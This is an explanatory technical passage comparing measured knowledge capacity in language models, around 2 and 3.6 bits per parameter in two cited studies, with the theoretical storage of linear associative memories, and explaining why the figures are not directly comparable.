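Counting every weight in a model avoids having to decide where the facts are stored. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models of different sizes on invented biographies, so they knew how much information the text contained. They found a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after rounding the weights to 8 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

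Both figures are well above the 0.72 bits per weight of the best linear map, but this doesn't mean that nonlinearity increases storage three to five times, because the 0.72 bits leave out the key and value vectors. At d = 1,000 and 46,500 facts, these vectors contain 93 million numbers, compared with one million in the matrix. With them included, the linear memory holds less than 0.01 bits per number. The language models' figures include every table and every layer, and training adjusts all of them.

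The value of 0.72 also applies only to large d and to facts with one value per key. At d = 1,000, the conjectured formula allows 66,700 facts, or 1.07 bits per weight by the same calculation. With only two possible values, a linear map stores about 2d facts, and only d numbers affect its answers. That is 2 bits for each of those d numbers, but only 0.002 bits for each weight in the full matrix. The same type of layer can therefore appear far worse than a language model or equal to one, depending on the facts and on which weights the experimenter counts.

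Another difference is that both language-model studies derive information from the model's loss, which gives partial credit for a good guess, whereas the threshold for a linear map requires every answer to be right. This matters little for a linear map with one value per key. Suppose a Hebbian matrix is given far more facts than it can store. The right value's score exceeds the average wrong score by d/√F standard deviations. If the scores are scaled to minimize the loss, the average loss is about log F − d²/(2F), compared with log F for uniform guessing. Over all F facts, the loss falls by d²/2 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.72 bits per weight, whatever the value of F.

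The two language-model figures are not directly comparable with each other either. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the facts about people that a model can give when asked, while Morris and colleagues measured how much of a set of random sequences a model had memorised. Both figures also depend on training and combine attention, MLPs and token tables, so neither shows how much the MLPs' nonlinearity contributes.

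Allen-Zhu and Li compared types of MLP within whole models. They found that an older architecture with ordinary MLPs stored at least as much as newer ones with gated MLPs, especially after short training. They attribute this to gated MLPs being less stable and harder to train, which is a difference in training, not capacity. With enough training, the two types may need about the same number of parameters, as Dugan and colleagues found for single layers.
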